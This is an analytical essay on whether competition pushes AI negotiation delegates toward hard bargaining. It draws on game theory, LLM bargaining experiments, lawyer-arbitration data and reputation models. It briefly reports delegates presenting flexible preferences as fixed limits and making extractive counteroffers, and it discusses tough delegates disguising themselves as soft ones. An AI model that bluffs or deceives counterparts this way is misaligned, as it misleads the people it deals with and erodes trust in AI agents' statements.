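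### When nobody can see the toughness

Whether toughness survives at all can depend on whether the other side can see it. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) compares two games. In a two-stage version of the Nash demand game, where both sides name a demand and get it only if the demands are compatible, tough behaviour survives, and selection can leave a population that wastes almost all of the surplus. In the ultimatum game, selection eliminates all tough behaviour as long as the proposer can't directly observe that the responder is committed to rejecting low offers.

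The second result matches the example market, where hidden toughness of 25 lowers a principal's average against a soft counterpart from 25 to 18.75. Against a tough counterpart, both products average 18.75. The soft product therefore gains share from any starting point, though slowly at first if almost everyone is tough.

But hidden toughness can survive if counterparts concede for reasons of their own. Brue, Shymanski and colleagues (2023), in *Relative Performance of Bilateral Multiattribute Negotiation Strategies in Open Markets*, simulated negotiations over several issues between strangers, using four simple kinds of software agent:

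- Hardliners never concede.
- Boulware agents concede only late in the negotiation.
- Conceders give way early.
- MiCRO agents make the smallest possible concession, and only after the other side has made one.

Nobody announces a type. If no deal is reached before the deadline, both sides get nothing.

Hardliners still survive because Boulware agents give way near the deadline, whether or not they have recognised that they are facing a hardliner. Brue and colleagues used the average results of each type against every other to work out where a market would settle if successful agents replaced unsuccessful ones. One possibility is a mix of about two-thirds Boulware agents and one-third hardliners. This is the Hawk–Dove pattern, and roughly one meeting in nine would be between two hardliners. A market of only hardliners couldn't last, because hardliners do worst when there are many of them.

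The other possible outcome is a market of only MiCRO agents, which do better against one another than any other type does against them. They do poorly when hardliners are common, so the market's starting point determines which outcome it reaches. Conceders lose out in both cases, although having more of them raises the average result for everyone. Brue and colleagues don't assume that agents copy one another, and their agents follow fixed formulas, so the exact shares are weak evidence about products built on language models.

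### Which AI strategies survive competition

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues at the University of Michigan, applies this kind of analysis to language models. The team had agents divide a set of items that each side valued differently. The agents were nine language-model variants, others trained by reinforcement learning and some simple rule-based strategies. The team treated the choice of agent as a move in a larger game, or meta-game, and estimated its payoffs from how the agents did against one another. They then looked for equilibria, meaning mixtures of agents in which nobody would gain by switching to a different one. This is a better test than a league table, where an agent can rank high by beating opponents that nobody would go on using.

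Tough, a completely rigid rule-based strategy, exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of total value and fairness and were also the hardest to exploit, so an agent could protect its principal without wrecking deals or taking an unfair share. Adding strategic guidance to the prompts reduced blatant mistakes.

Tough's success against some models supports the first step of the worry, that rigid delegates can do well against products now in use. It doesn't show that they will keep doing well, because Tough gains from models that give in, and the vendors of those models have a strong incentive to fix them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking of companies is out of date, but Tough's success against models that give in fits Ellingsen's point about flexibility.

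*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 30 models and over 5,000 games, in which agents did things like divide items and negotiate treaties. As agents became more capable, they created more value in total and also took more from weaker opponents. A market that selects for capability would therefore miss fewer possible gains, but people with older or cheaper delegates could still end up worse off. Giving models more time to think didn't reliably improve their bargaining.

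None of these experiments let products gain and lose real customers, so the models are still the best guide to how far toughness would spread. In the models, selection on true results removes toughness unless counterparts respond to it, either because they can see it or because they tend to give way before a deadline. If they do respond, the outcome depends most on the range of products on offer. The same soft delegate loses the whole market to a rival of toughness 25, keeps half of it against one of 50 and drives out one of 70. How many deals the surviving delegates then lose depends on how much the surplus varies and how much a failed deal costs.

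Today's delegates mostly keep their instructions private, which should limit toughness, but many also concede readily, which rewards it. Toughness could therefore spread for a while, with accommodating agents losing out. If vendors respond by making those agents firmer, the theoretical models give little reason to expect toughness to keep increasing indefinitely, though it could still settle at a level where many worthwhile deals fail.

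## Race to the bottom or tragedy of the commons

In both a race to the bottom and a tragedy of the commons, everyone in a market makes a sensible choice and all of them end up worse off, but the causes differ. In a race to the bottom, competitors lower a standard to win customers, while in a tragedy of the commons, people use up something they share. Hard bargaining by AI delegates only partly fits each description, because much of what one side loses to a tough delegate goes to the other side.

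### How states competed for company charters

The idea of a race to the bottom owes much to American company law. A company chartered in a US state follows that state's rules on how managers run it, wherever it does business, and pays the state fees. State laws once limited how much capital a company could have and which businesses it could enter.

Brandeis (1933), in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, from a Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores, described how states dropped those limits in a race "not of diligence but of laxity". New Jersey let companies own shares in other companies, and businesses from elsewhere took out charters there. New York loosened its law in 1890. Two years later, its governor approved a special charter for General Electric because the company would otherwise have gone to New Jersey. According to Brandeis, the big industrial states still thought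 the limits desirable but dropped them because companies could evade them so easily.

In 1974, the law professor William Cary wrote of a "race for the bottom" in protecting shareholders from abuse by managers. Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977, and his reply became the basis for the opposite view, that states compete in a race to the top (Ahdieh 2012). Investors will pay less for shares in a company whose charter lets managers cheat them, so managers who need capital have a reason to choose a state with good law. *Judging Close Corporations* describes the resulting prediction that states competing for charter fees will pass laws that maximize the value of shareholders' investments.

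Since 2024, several large companies have left Delaware for states such as Texas and Nevada, after Delaware court rulings that increased the risk of shareholder lawsuits. Cary's followers could still see these moves as managers escaping scrutiny, while Winter's could see them as a market correction to courts that had become too costly for shareholders themselves.

Cary and Winter disagree about whether the people who choose the law also suffer from a bad choice. With AI delegates, the standard being chosen is how readily a delegate concedes. The vendor sets it, the user may adjust it with instructions, and the buyer chooses among products. If buyers can measure their results, competition gives them what they want, much as Winter argued. But a tough delegate first harms the counterpart, who had no say in the choice.

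Cary's version of the race to the bottom better fits a company whose purchasing managers look only at the discounts in signed contracts, because its shareholders bear the losses from deals that fall through.

Late buyers in the example market are also much like New York, which loosened its law to stop losing charters. They switch to the tough product only to recover part of what they have lost. But the word "bottom" is misleading. Brandeis's states could keep removing limits until none were left, whereas vendors in the example market stop at a toughness of 25 because anything higher costs their own customers money.

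### Transfers and losses

A delegate that concedes less is a lower standard only from the counterpart's point of view. When AJ Stuyvenberg's internet bill fell by $25 a month, Verizon's income fell by the same amount. This was a transfer, so apart from an hour of a customer service worker's time, the two sides together were no poorer.

The two sides end up with less in total when negotiations break down or are delayed, when either side spends money defending against the other, and when either withholds information that would have led to a better deal.

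Toughness usually transfers some of the gains from one side to the other and destroys some. In the example market, a principal who switches from a soft delegate to one of toughness 25, against a soft counterpart, gains 7.8 per meeting, while the counterpart loses 10.9. About 70% of that loss is a transfer to the principal, and the other 3.1 is lost in failed deals. If the counterpart then also switches to toughness 25, the combined gain falls by a further 9.4, three times as much. Most of the waste therefore comes when the counterpart responds in kind, and the counterpart's complaint about the first switch is mostly about who gets the money.

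### What happened when both sides hired lawyers

*Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) models this kind of escalation among human agents. In its model of a dispute, a lawyer costs *x* and shifts the expected award by *a* in the client's favor. If only one side hires a lawyer, that side gains *a* − *x* and the other loses *a*. If both do, the shifts cancel and each side loses *x*. As long as *a* is larger than *x*, each side does better with a lawyer whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither had a lawyer than if both did. In this model, lawyers only move money between the two sides, and their fees reduce the combined amount the sides keep.

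Ashenfelter and colleagues tested the model on pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and firefighters from 1978 to 1995. When the two sides couldn't agree, each submitted a final offer, and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two. The table gives their results for 814 of these cases, along with figures they took from earlier studies of other disputes.

| Dispute and outcome | No lawyers | Only this side has one | Only the other side has one | Both have one |
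|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey pay disputes: employer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Dismissal grievances: union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Pittsburgh civil claims: share of claim awarded to plaintiff | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| California custody disputes: mother gets custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

In New Jersey arbitration, having a lawyer increased either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points, after adjusting for the two sides' offers. A union's lawyer increased the raise that arbitrators favored by 2.1% of wages, and an employer's lawyer reduced it by 2.5% of wages. The union typically paid about $5,000 in fees, and the employer paid up to $15,000. Ashenfelter and colleagues calculate that hiring a lawyer was well worth the cost even in disputes covering only 5 to 10 employees.

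The advantage essentially vanished when both sides hired a lawyer. Employers then won 45% of cases, against 41% when neither side had one, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Only 61 cases involved no lawyers, which implies a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The effects of hiring a lawyer are nearly equal in size for the two sides and push in opposite directions, which is better evidence that they cancel.

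Both sides had lawyers in 30% of arbitration cases in 1978 and in 67% from 1990 to 1995. By the end of the period, each side used one in about 90% of cases. Employers started later than unions, and those with more experience of arbitration were somewhat more likely to hire a lawyer, which suggests that some of them learned from bad experiences. The data are observational, so if lawyers tended to take stronger cases, they may have helped less than the figures suggest.

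A plaintiff's lawyer in Pittsburgh traditionally took a third of the award. When both sides had lawyers, the plaintiff kept about 43% of the claim after this fee, compared with 60% when neither did. Hiring a lawyer helped plaintiffs mainly as a defense against the other side's lawyer. It raised their share from 24% to 43% when the opponent had a lawyer, but would have lowered it slightly, from 60% to about 55%, when the opponent did not.

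Lawyers aren't necessarily tough. From 1978 to 1983, the two sides' final offers in New Jersey were about 0.6 percentage points closer together when the employer had a lawyer, which suggests that lawyers talked employers out of unrealistic offers. This effect disappeared in later years. Arbitration always ends in an award, so no deal could fall through. The study is evidence that two sides can escalate their spending until the benefits cancel, but it has little bearing on whether tough agents cause breakdowns.

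AI delegates would mainly change what it costs to escalate a dispute. Meta's Muse makes phone calls for $20 a month, so people might use a delegate in disputes far too small to justify a lawyer. But if both sides spend very little, they also waste very little on fees, so any serious loss would have to come from failed deals, wasted time or buyers paying more and more for better models. Ashenfelter and colleagues note that if a bigger fee buys a bigger advantage, each side will keep spending until the last dollar brings in only a dollar. Vendors of premium delegates could profit from this incentive by selling to both sides of a negotiation.

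### Agents that know how much they can take

AI agents can also become more demanding without being asked to, because they know more about the other side. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in three kinds of market. They told every agent to maximize its own gain and varied what it knew about the others. They distinguish value discovery (finding deals that create gains) from value capture (securing more of those gains for oneself).

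In the trading game, two agents running on the same model exchanged units of two resources. Each agent knew either exactly how much the other valued each resource or only which one the other valued more. Pairs of GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 97.7% of the possible combined gains when they knew only the ranking, and 90.8% when they knew the exact values.

A negotiation between two Claude Sonnet 5 agents shows how knowing more can lower the combined gain. When the agents knew only the ranking, they swapped two units for two and achieved the maximum combined gain. When they knew exact values, one agent gave up one unit and got two. That agent did better for itself, but it kept a unit that was worth more to the other agent, so the combined gain was only 75% of the maximum.

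Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers the other side's gain and the combined gain. In markets where the agent moving second had more opportunity to make such offers, exact values raised GPT-6 Sol's extractive counteroffers from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum combined gain, while the first agent's fell by 22.5. About half of the first agent's loss therefore went to the second agent, and the rest went to neither.

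The results differed by model. Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 72.1% to 85.6% with exact values, and GPT-6 Luna's rose from 68.9% to 79.0%. Luna also made more extractive counteroffers, but its pairs still earned more in total. For weaker traders, the gains from finding better deals evidently exceeded the losses from fighting over them.

When two agents bargained over a single price, fuller information mostly affected how they split the money. With four messages, pairs of GPT-5.1 agents who knew each other's exact limits reached a deal 93.3% of the time, compared with 70% for pairs told only whether a workable price existed. But the deals became lopsided. With only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. Erdogan and colleagues' score for this game counts balance as well as agreement, so it fell even though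 more pairs reached deals.

The auctions had much larger losses. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price simultaneously, and the highest bids were matched with the lowest asking prices. When the agents knew everyone's exact values and costs, sellers asked for larger markups with every model, and buyers bid further below their own values with nearly every model. Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%. The right buyers and sellers were still being paired, but their prices no longer overlapped, so trades broke down and nobody captured the missing gains.

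The auction losses also appeared when the researchers mixed different models, but were smaller, at 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. The markets were artificial, and some were designed to make extraction possible. Still, the same model demanded more when it had information about how much it could take, so a delegate's toughness may be less fixed than the number t in the example market.

### What tough delegates might use up

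If agents use what they know to extract more, people have a reason to tell them less, which makes the idea of a commons relevant.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the tragedy of the commons famous in 1968 with the example of a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders share one. An extra cow earns its owner $100 but causes $150 of damage to the grazing, or $15 for each herder. The owner gains $85 and adds the cow, although the group loses $50. If every herder reasons the same way, they ruin the pasture.

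The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that this outcome isn't inevitable. In laboratory experiments, isolated and anonymous people took too much from a shared resource, but letting them talk reduced the overuse. On the California coast, water producers who were draining the same groundwater basin met monthly in a private association and later campaigned for a special district to replenish it. Ostrom also defined a common-pool resource more precisely, as one where what one person takes is no longer available to others and where it is difficult to keep people out.

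The surplus in a single negotiation doesn't meet this definition, because only two parties have access to it. A tough delegate harms its counterpart directly, not through a shared resource. But many delegates also rely on things that counterparts bring to a negotiation.

The best candidate for a commons is businesses' willingness to negotiate with AI agents at all. If a few stubborn delegates keep a company's staff on the phone for an hour, the company may start hanging up on every AI caller, including the reasonable ones. Each wasteful call uses up some patience, and no user can stop other people's agents from calling. Many businesses already hang up on Muse, but they may just dislike talking to machines, so this isn't evidence that hard bargaining has used up their patience.

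Negotiators could also stop believing each other's stated limits. Delegates in Pan and colleagues' experiment sometimes presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit. If counterparts catch enough of these bluffs, a buyer who truly can't pay more than $55 will find it harder to convince anyone. Tough bargaining doesn't do this damage without bluffing, and a delegate that always kept to its stated limits would make such statements more believable.

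Willingness to disclose information may be the most valuable of the three. When Erdogan and colleagues increased the number of resources from two to ten, exact values improved the combined result for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's combined result rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. People who had learned to withhold information around AI agents would therefore lose most in complicated negotiations, where agents need it to find good trades.

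All three are commons only while counterparts treat all AI delegates alike. If a company could tell the products apart, it could hang up on the stubborn ones and keep talking to the rest. Each vendor would then bear the consequences of its own delegate's behavior.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that only consumers have tough delegates, and that companies previously had the upper hand. The Business Times mentions retailers that use AI for "surveillance pricing", working out which customers will stay or leave at a given price. Its columnist's Muse agent offered to call an internet provider and ask for the retention team, whose job is to keep customers from leaving. Such teams normally have discounts to give, so a delegate that presses for one is unlikely to make the negotiation break down. Most of the effect is a transfer from the company to the customer, which many people would think fair.

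Hard bargaining could still be costly if the company really won't concede. In the example market, a customer who switches from a soft delegate to one that matches the company's toughness of 25 gets an even split, but gains only 4.7 per meeting while the company loses 14.1. Companies might also raise their standard prices to pay for the discounts, which would move money from customers without delegates to customers with them.

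When many sellers compete, a tough buyer loses little by walking away. Suppose a bike is worth $90 to a buyer who can get an identical one down the street for $62. That buyer's reservation value for the first bike is $62, so a delegate that turns down $65 isn't being tough. If it turned down $60 and had to buy the other bike, its principal would lose only $2. The seller may lose more, but it can look for another buyer. In such a market, hard bargaining pushes prices toward sellers' costs, which is ordinary competition.

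Having many traders does not by itself prevent lost trades. In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, which had three buyers and three sellers, some models still missed more than a third of the possible gains, but their agents had only one chance to name a price. Competition limits the losses from tough bargaining when a buyer whose first negotiation fails can try another seller. A market of AI delegates could make this very easy if starting another negotiation costs almost nothing.

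The losses are largest when both sides are tough and need each other. Suppose a factory and the only supplier of a custom part disagree over $40,000, and each loses $10,000 for every week without a contract. After two weeks, the delay has cost them a combined $40,000, as much as the whole amount in dispute, even if they eventually agree. "Arms race" describes this better than "race to the bottom" or "tragedy of the commons", because each side's toughness is a response to the other's. The losses didn't require buyers to prefer a lower standard, and the two companies haven't depleted anything that others share.

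New Jersey's towns and police unions also had to bargain with each other. Arbitration spared them costly strikes, but they spent money on lawyers whose effects largely canceled out. Some employers and unions elsewhere avoid this expense by agreeing in their contracts to send certain grievances to expedited arbitration, which usually bars both sides from using lawyers.

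## Whether reputation and repeat dealings hold toughness back

A town and its police union will bargain again when the current contract runs out, and each will remember how the other behaved, whereas two strangers haggling over a bike probably won't meet again. If bargaining hard now leads to worse deals later, buyers who look beyond a single negotiation have less reason to choose tough delegates. The fourth premise, that nothing offsets the pressure toward toughness, could then be false.

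Counterparts can hurt a hard bargainer by bargaining hard in return, dealing with someone else or keeping quiet about what they need. But a reputation for toughness can be an asset, because people who expect the other side never to give way may concede without a fight. Both effects depend on counterparts knowing whom they face, so better memory of past dealings strengthens both.

### How much counterparts have to remember

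Suppose the example market offers only delegates of toughness 0 (soft) and 25 (tough). When two soft delegates bargain, each principal gets 25. A principal who switches to a tough delegate gets 32.8 against a soft one. The toughness becomes visible once bargaining begins, after the other principal has chosen a delegate. In later dealings, the other principal may know about it before choosing.

Let d be the weight that a principal gives to all later meetings together, which leaves 1 − d for today's. Let q be the probability that a later counterpart recognizes a past hard bargainer before choosing its own delegate. A counterpart that does so sends a tough delegate, and each side gets 18.75. One that doesn't sends a soft delegate, and the hard bargainer gets 32.8 again. A principal who turns tough and stays tough therefore averages

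(1 − d) × 32.8 + d × [q × 18.75 + (1 − q) × 32.8] = 32.8 − 14.1dq.

Staying soft brings 25 every time. That is at least as good only if 14.1dq is at least 7.8, so dq must be at least 5/9, or about 56%.

If counterparts always recognize a hard bargainer, later meetings need only slightly more than half the weight to hold toughness back, which a factory that reorders parts every month would easily meet. If the chance of recognition, q, is below 5/9, the weight on later meetings, d, would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so no amount of repetition is enough. For example, when counterparts recognize a hard bargainer half the time, the hard bargainer averages 25.8 in the long run and still beats a soft one.

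Counterparts can mistake a delegate whose principal has a high reservation value for a stubborn one, and such mistakes make the condition harder to meet. If counterparts wrongly retaliate against soft delegates in a fifth of later meetings, q must be at least 71%, even for a principal who cares only about the future. Anyone who retaliates also acquires a record of hard bargaining, so the next counterpart needs to know why they retaliated.

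The counterpart also has to be willing to retaliate. Against a delegate of toughness 25, it earns 18.75 by being equally tough and 14.1 by being soft, so it gains by retaliating. Against a delegate of toughness 50, it earns nothing by retaliating and 6.25 by being soft, so a counterpart that recognized such a delegate would do better to be soft. A reputation for toughness can therefore help a very tough delegate, even though it leads counterparts to punish a moderately tough one.

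Even when d times q is high enough, softness isn't guaranteed. If both sides expect toughness at every meeting, neither gains by being soft alone. Under what game theorists call a folk theorem, a wide range of outcomes can be self-sustaining when players care enough about the future. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, note that theory therefore doesn't predict how two sides in a long relationship will split the surplus. To get a prediction, they add a small chance that each player follows some fixed pattern of behavior. Economists use the same approach to explain why a reputation for stubbornness can help a bargainer.

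### When a stubborn reputation pays

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, show how a few obstinate bargainers can change everyone else's behavior. In their model, two sides divide a surplus, and both lose from delay. Each side is probably an ordinary bargainer but may be an obstinate one, who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Ordinary bargainers who soften their demands reveal that they aren't obstinate, and soon have to concede. So ordinary bargainers copy the obstinate ones, and the two sides try to outwait each other.

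Suppose both sides demand 70% of the surplus, and each day of waiting shrinks whatever a side eventually gets by about 10%. A side that gives in gets 30%, so it loses 3 percentage points by waiting a day, but it gains 40 points if the other side gives in first. Waiting is worthwhile only if the other side has at least about a 7.5% chance of giving in each day, and in equilibrium each side gives in at that rate. If each side has a 10% chance of being obstinate, the standoff can last for about a month, by which point any side still holding out is certain to be obstinate.

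The table shows what an ordinary bargainer on each side can expect to get, after subtracting losses from delay, in this case and two variations. The figures come from Abreu and Gul's formulas.

| Demands (first side, second side) | Chance of being obstinate | First side's result | Second side's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 10% and 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% and 70% | 20% and 10% | 50% | 30% |
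| 60% and 70% | 10% and 10% | 43% | 40% |

In the first case, neither side does better than if it had given in on the first day, because the losses from delay cancel the gains from holding out. In the second case, the side that looks less stubborn gives in immediately half the time. A vendor would therefore want its product to be known as the more stubborn one. But if a rival product earned the same reputation, both would be back at 30%.

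The last row shows an advantage of moderation. A side that demands 60% offers the other side 40%, so the other side loses more by waiting than it would under a tougher demand, and it often settles at once. This advantage grows as obstinate bargainers become rarer, and Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears as the proportion of obstinate bargainers approaches zero.

Good alternatives to a deal can remove the reason to imitate stubborn bargainers. In *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, Compte and Jehiel (2002) consider bargainers who would rather leave than accept an obstinate party's demand. Nobody gives in to that demand, so an ordinary bargainer gains nothing by making it. Ordinary bargainers reveal that they are not obstinate as soon as possible, and two of them agree without delay.

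Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory and found that people did imitate stubborn types that the experimenters introduced. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, added the option to leave. Their 392 participants, recruited from universities in Norway and Denmark, took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% each round. In some sessions, everyone knew they had a one-in-four chance of facing a computer program that always demanded 70%.

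When players had no alternative to agreement, 45% of the people opened by demanding exactly 70%. When either side could end the talks and leave both with a third of the current sum, only 13% did. Heggedal and colleagues estimate that about a third of the people in the first group were imitating the program.

The option to leave reduced delay but didn't increase the total that people took home. When two people were matched, the responder left immediately in 16% to 18% of games, which gave up a third of the money. Some responders preferred leaving with less to accepting an unfair split. An AI delegate told only to get as much as possible might not leave for less, so the option to leave could reduce waste more among AI delegates than it did among students.

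In sessions without the program, only about one person in ten demanded more than two-thirds, whether or not they could leave. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that people had no shared idea of what a stubborn opponent would demand, so they had nothing definite to imitate. A widely used AI product could create that shared idea. If everyone knew that one popular delegate always demanded 70%, other delegates might start demanding it too, even if the popular one gained no more users.

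Selection may not eliminate stubborn bargainers. In *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, Abreu and Sethi assume that sophisticated behavior carries a small penalty relative to following a fixed rule. However small that penalty is, a stable population must include some bargainers who follow fixed rules. The outcome can be anything from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire surplus. The assumption seems reasonable for software, because a delegate with a fixed demand needs less computing than one that studies each counterpart.

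### Choosing whom to deal with

A delegate that doesn't reach a deal with one partner can often reach one with another. If soft delegates in the example market can recognize and choose one another, their principals get 25 each, while delegates of toughness 25 have to deal among themselves and earn 18.75. This requires no repeat dealings or retaliation. The sorting doesn't have to be perfect, since a newly launched tough product falls behind once more than 5/9 of its meetings are with equally tough delegates. The threshold is the same as before because meeting tough partners lowers a delegate's earnings as much as retaliation does.

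Refusing to deal is an even stronger penalty. If a recognized hard bargainer gets no deal, d times q has to reach only 5/21, or about 24%, to sustain softness. A counterpart that can deal with a soft delegate instead would also gain by refusing. But the penalty is mild if the hard bargainer can quickly find someone else who doesn't recognize it.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, ask which preferences survive when people choose their partners instead of meeting at random. Purely selfish people may get stuck in outcomes that waste some of the possible gains. People who care only about the combined gain avoid that waste, but they accept bad splits and others exploit them. When everyone can see each other's type, two types can prevail, those who put the combined gain first and their own share second, and those who value only dealings with their own type and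 seek the largest combined gain within them.

When types are hidden, only the second kind keeps its advantage. Leaving a bad partner can be too risky for a member of the first kind, because the next partner might be worse. A member of the second kind gets nothing it values from outsiders, so it loses nothing by leaving them to look for its own kind. Wang and Wu show that members of the second kind end up matched with each other and bargain efficiently.

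The closest AI equivalent would be a delegate that deals only with other delegates of the same product. These delegates could avoid breakdowns among themselves, but their users would miss good deals with everyone else. The model also assumes that finding a new partner takes no effort or money. That is roughly true for an agent buying a used book online, but not for someone whose area has only one internet provider.

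A tough product might also pass itself off as a soft one until the counterpart has turned down its other options. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) studies agents that can evolve the ability to deceive at some cost. It defines the effective cost of deception as the lowest ratio of that cost to the chance of fooling the least sophisticated opponents. In a broad class of games, an efficient outcome is stable only if the effective cost exceeds what an individual could gain by breaking away.

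In the example market, a tough delegate gains 7.8 per meeting against a soft one. If a disguise works half the time, its effective cost is twice what the vendor spends on it. A disguise that costs the equivalent of 3 per meeting therefore has an effective cost of 6, which is less than the gain, so softness doesn't last. If the disguise costs 4, its effective cost is 8, which is more than the gain, and softness holds. Anything that makes it cheaper for one delegate to imitate another therefore weakens partner choice as a restraint on toughness.

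People also seem to treat AI counterparts, as a group, worse than human ones. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,234 participants in the United States. Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, and the points lost value as time passed. Each player saw the other two labeled as human or AI, but all three were human and none knew their own label.

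In groups with both labels, players labeled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labeled as human. Human-labeled players got into 88.2% of the final deals and AI-labeled players into 83.5%, but about 71% of the earnings gap came from the worse terms that AI-labeled players got in the deals they did join. When human-labeled players faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposals offered an average of 3.3 points to the human-labeled opponent and 2.4 to the AI-labeled one.

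Godazgar and colleagues told some participants that the AI players were acting on behalf of people, but this did not clearly narrow the gap. The gap was 14.8 pence per round with that description and 16.0 pence when the AI players were described as acting for themselves. The experiment can't rule out a small reduction.

The experimenters assigned the labels, so the penalty in this experiment had nothing to do with toughness. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds with the same partners. If businesses treat AI delegates this way, a vendor won't get better offers by making its product softer. The vendor might even have a reason to make it tougher, because a delegate that starts with worse offers has to hold out longer to reach an even split.

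### Lawyers with a reputation for cooperating

Most people who sue each other never do so again, but their lawyers may meet in many more cases. Gilson and Mnookin argued in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) that clients can use their lawyers' repeat dealings to commit themselves to cooperating. In their example, two parties dispute $100. Each can disclose what it knows or hide unfavorable facts, which forces the other to spend $15 uncovering some of them. If both disclose, each gets $50. If both hide facts, each gets $35. If only one hides facts, it gets $70 and the other gets $15.

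By the same calculation as in the example market, repeated lawsuits between the same clients would sustain disclosure only if d times q were at least 4/7, or about 57%. For most clients, d is close to zero. Gilson and Mnookin doubt that the many stages within a single lawsuit help. Both sides can foresee the last stage and have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the stage before it, and so on back to the start.

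The lawyers are in a different position because they care about future cases. Suppose each client has to reveal its choice of lawyer before the case starts. A client that chose a cooperative lawyer can switch without penalty if the other side didn't choose one, but after that nobody can switch. Choosing a cooperative lawyer is then safe, because the client ends up either in a cooperative case or in the same fight it would have had anyway.

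Clients pay more for a lawyer with a reputation for cooperating, and the lawyer loses that premium if word spreads that they hid documents. For that to happen, the opposing lawyer only has to notice the misconduct and tell others. A contract to cooperate is a poor substitute because enforcing it means proving the misconduct to a judge, which is often much harder.

Gilson and Mnookin also describe how cooperation between lawyers can fail. Two opposing lawyers might quietly prolong a case to earn more fees, or an important client might pressure a cooperative lawyer to fight. They found cooperation among some elite family lawyers in California, while many people thought commercial litigators had become more aggressive. They say one factor is the size of the legal market, presumably because lawyers in a small market hear about each other's conduct.

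Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the idea on 86 Harvard Law School students. The "lawyers" were fixed rules for playing ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, so the experiment is unusually close to choosing among software delegates. One rule always cooperated, another never did, and the third followed a mixture the student set in advance.

Of the 40 students who chose a lawyer with no option to switch, 17.5% chose the cooperative one. The other 46 could replace a cooperative lawyer if the other side hadn't also chosen one, and 76.1% of them chose the cooperative lawyer. All nine students whose cooperative lawyer faced a different kind switched, so the threat to fight back was evidently real.

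This experiment is good evidence that people will choose a soft delegate when they know what the other side has chosen and can still respond. In the example market, the same procedure would leave principals with either two soft delegates or two tough ones, so choosing a soft one first would be safe. But the students knew exactly how each lawyer would behave, so Croson and Mnookin didn't test whether people can learn that from experience, or whether a good reputation lasts once someone has a reason to abuse it.

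AI delegates would make it easier to respond before bargaining starts, because changing a setting is quicker than hiring another lawyer. But changing it later is just as easy. Gilson and Mnookin point out that dismissing a lawyer halfway through a case is expensive, since the client has to pay a new one to learn the facts. A new AI delegate could read the file in seconds. A user could therefore start with a cooperative product, wait for the other side to reveal what it needs, and then switch to a tough one.

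A reputation for toughness can also make counterparts less forthcoming. In *Tough guys finish last*, Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002) paired relatively inexperienced negotiators with more experienced ones to negotiate by email. They told half of the inexperienced negotiators that their counterpart was an expert at claiming value. Those negotiators judged their counterpart's intentions more harshly, competed more and did less to find trades that would help both sides. Their pairs had a lower combined gain than the others.

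The experienced negotiators normally used their skill to get more for themselves, but those given a tough reputation did not. Since Tinsley and colleagues invented the reputations and assigned them at random, the difference came from what the counterparts believed. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Let Your Reputation Precede You*, which summarizes a series of studies by Tinsley and O'Connor, reports that negotiators with a tough reputation did worse than those with an unknown reputation, while those known for collaborating did better.

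These results concern negotiations over several issues, where people need information from each other to find good trades. They are much weaker evidence about negotiations over a phone bill, where a counterpart has little to hold back except how far it will go on price. The experienced negotiators also had a reputation for competing hard, not for holding to a fixed limit.

### One product, millions of principals

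An AI product can gain a reputation far faster than a lawyer can, because a phone company might deal with hundreds of its users in a day. Like Gilson and Mnookin's lawyer, the vendor expects its product to meet the same companies again, so later meetings matter a great deal to it. The vendor may be harder to corrupt than a lawyer with one important client, because no user who pays $20 a month can make it worth risking the product's reputation. A corporation that buys delegates for its whole purchasing department might have more influence.

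But the record belongs to the product, while the user benefits from hard bargaining. Someone who tells a normally soft delegate to hold out can get a better price today, partly because the counterpart expected the delegate to give in. Millions of other users share the damage to the product's reputation. Even if that reputation is very clear, counterparts may be unable to recognize the particular user, so d times q is close to zero for that user.

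A vendor could protect its product's reputation by limiting how much instructions can change the way it bargains. Anthropic's Project Deal found no detectable benefit from requests to be aggressive. If that was because the delegates barely changed how they bargained, a counterpart could learn most of what it needed to know from the model's name. Some buyers want a delegate that does what they ask, though, and they might choose a rival that offers more control.

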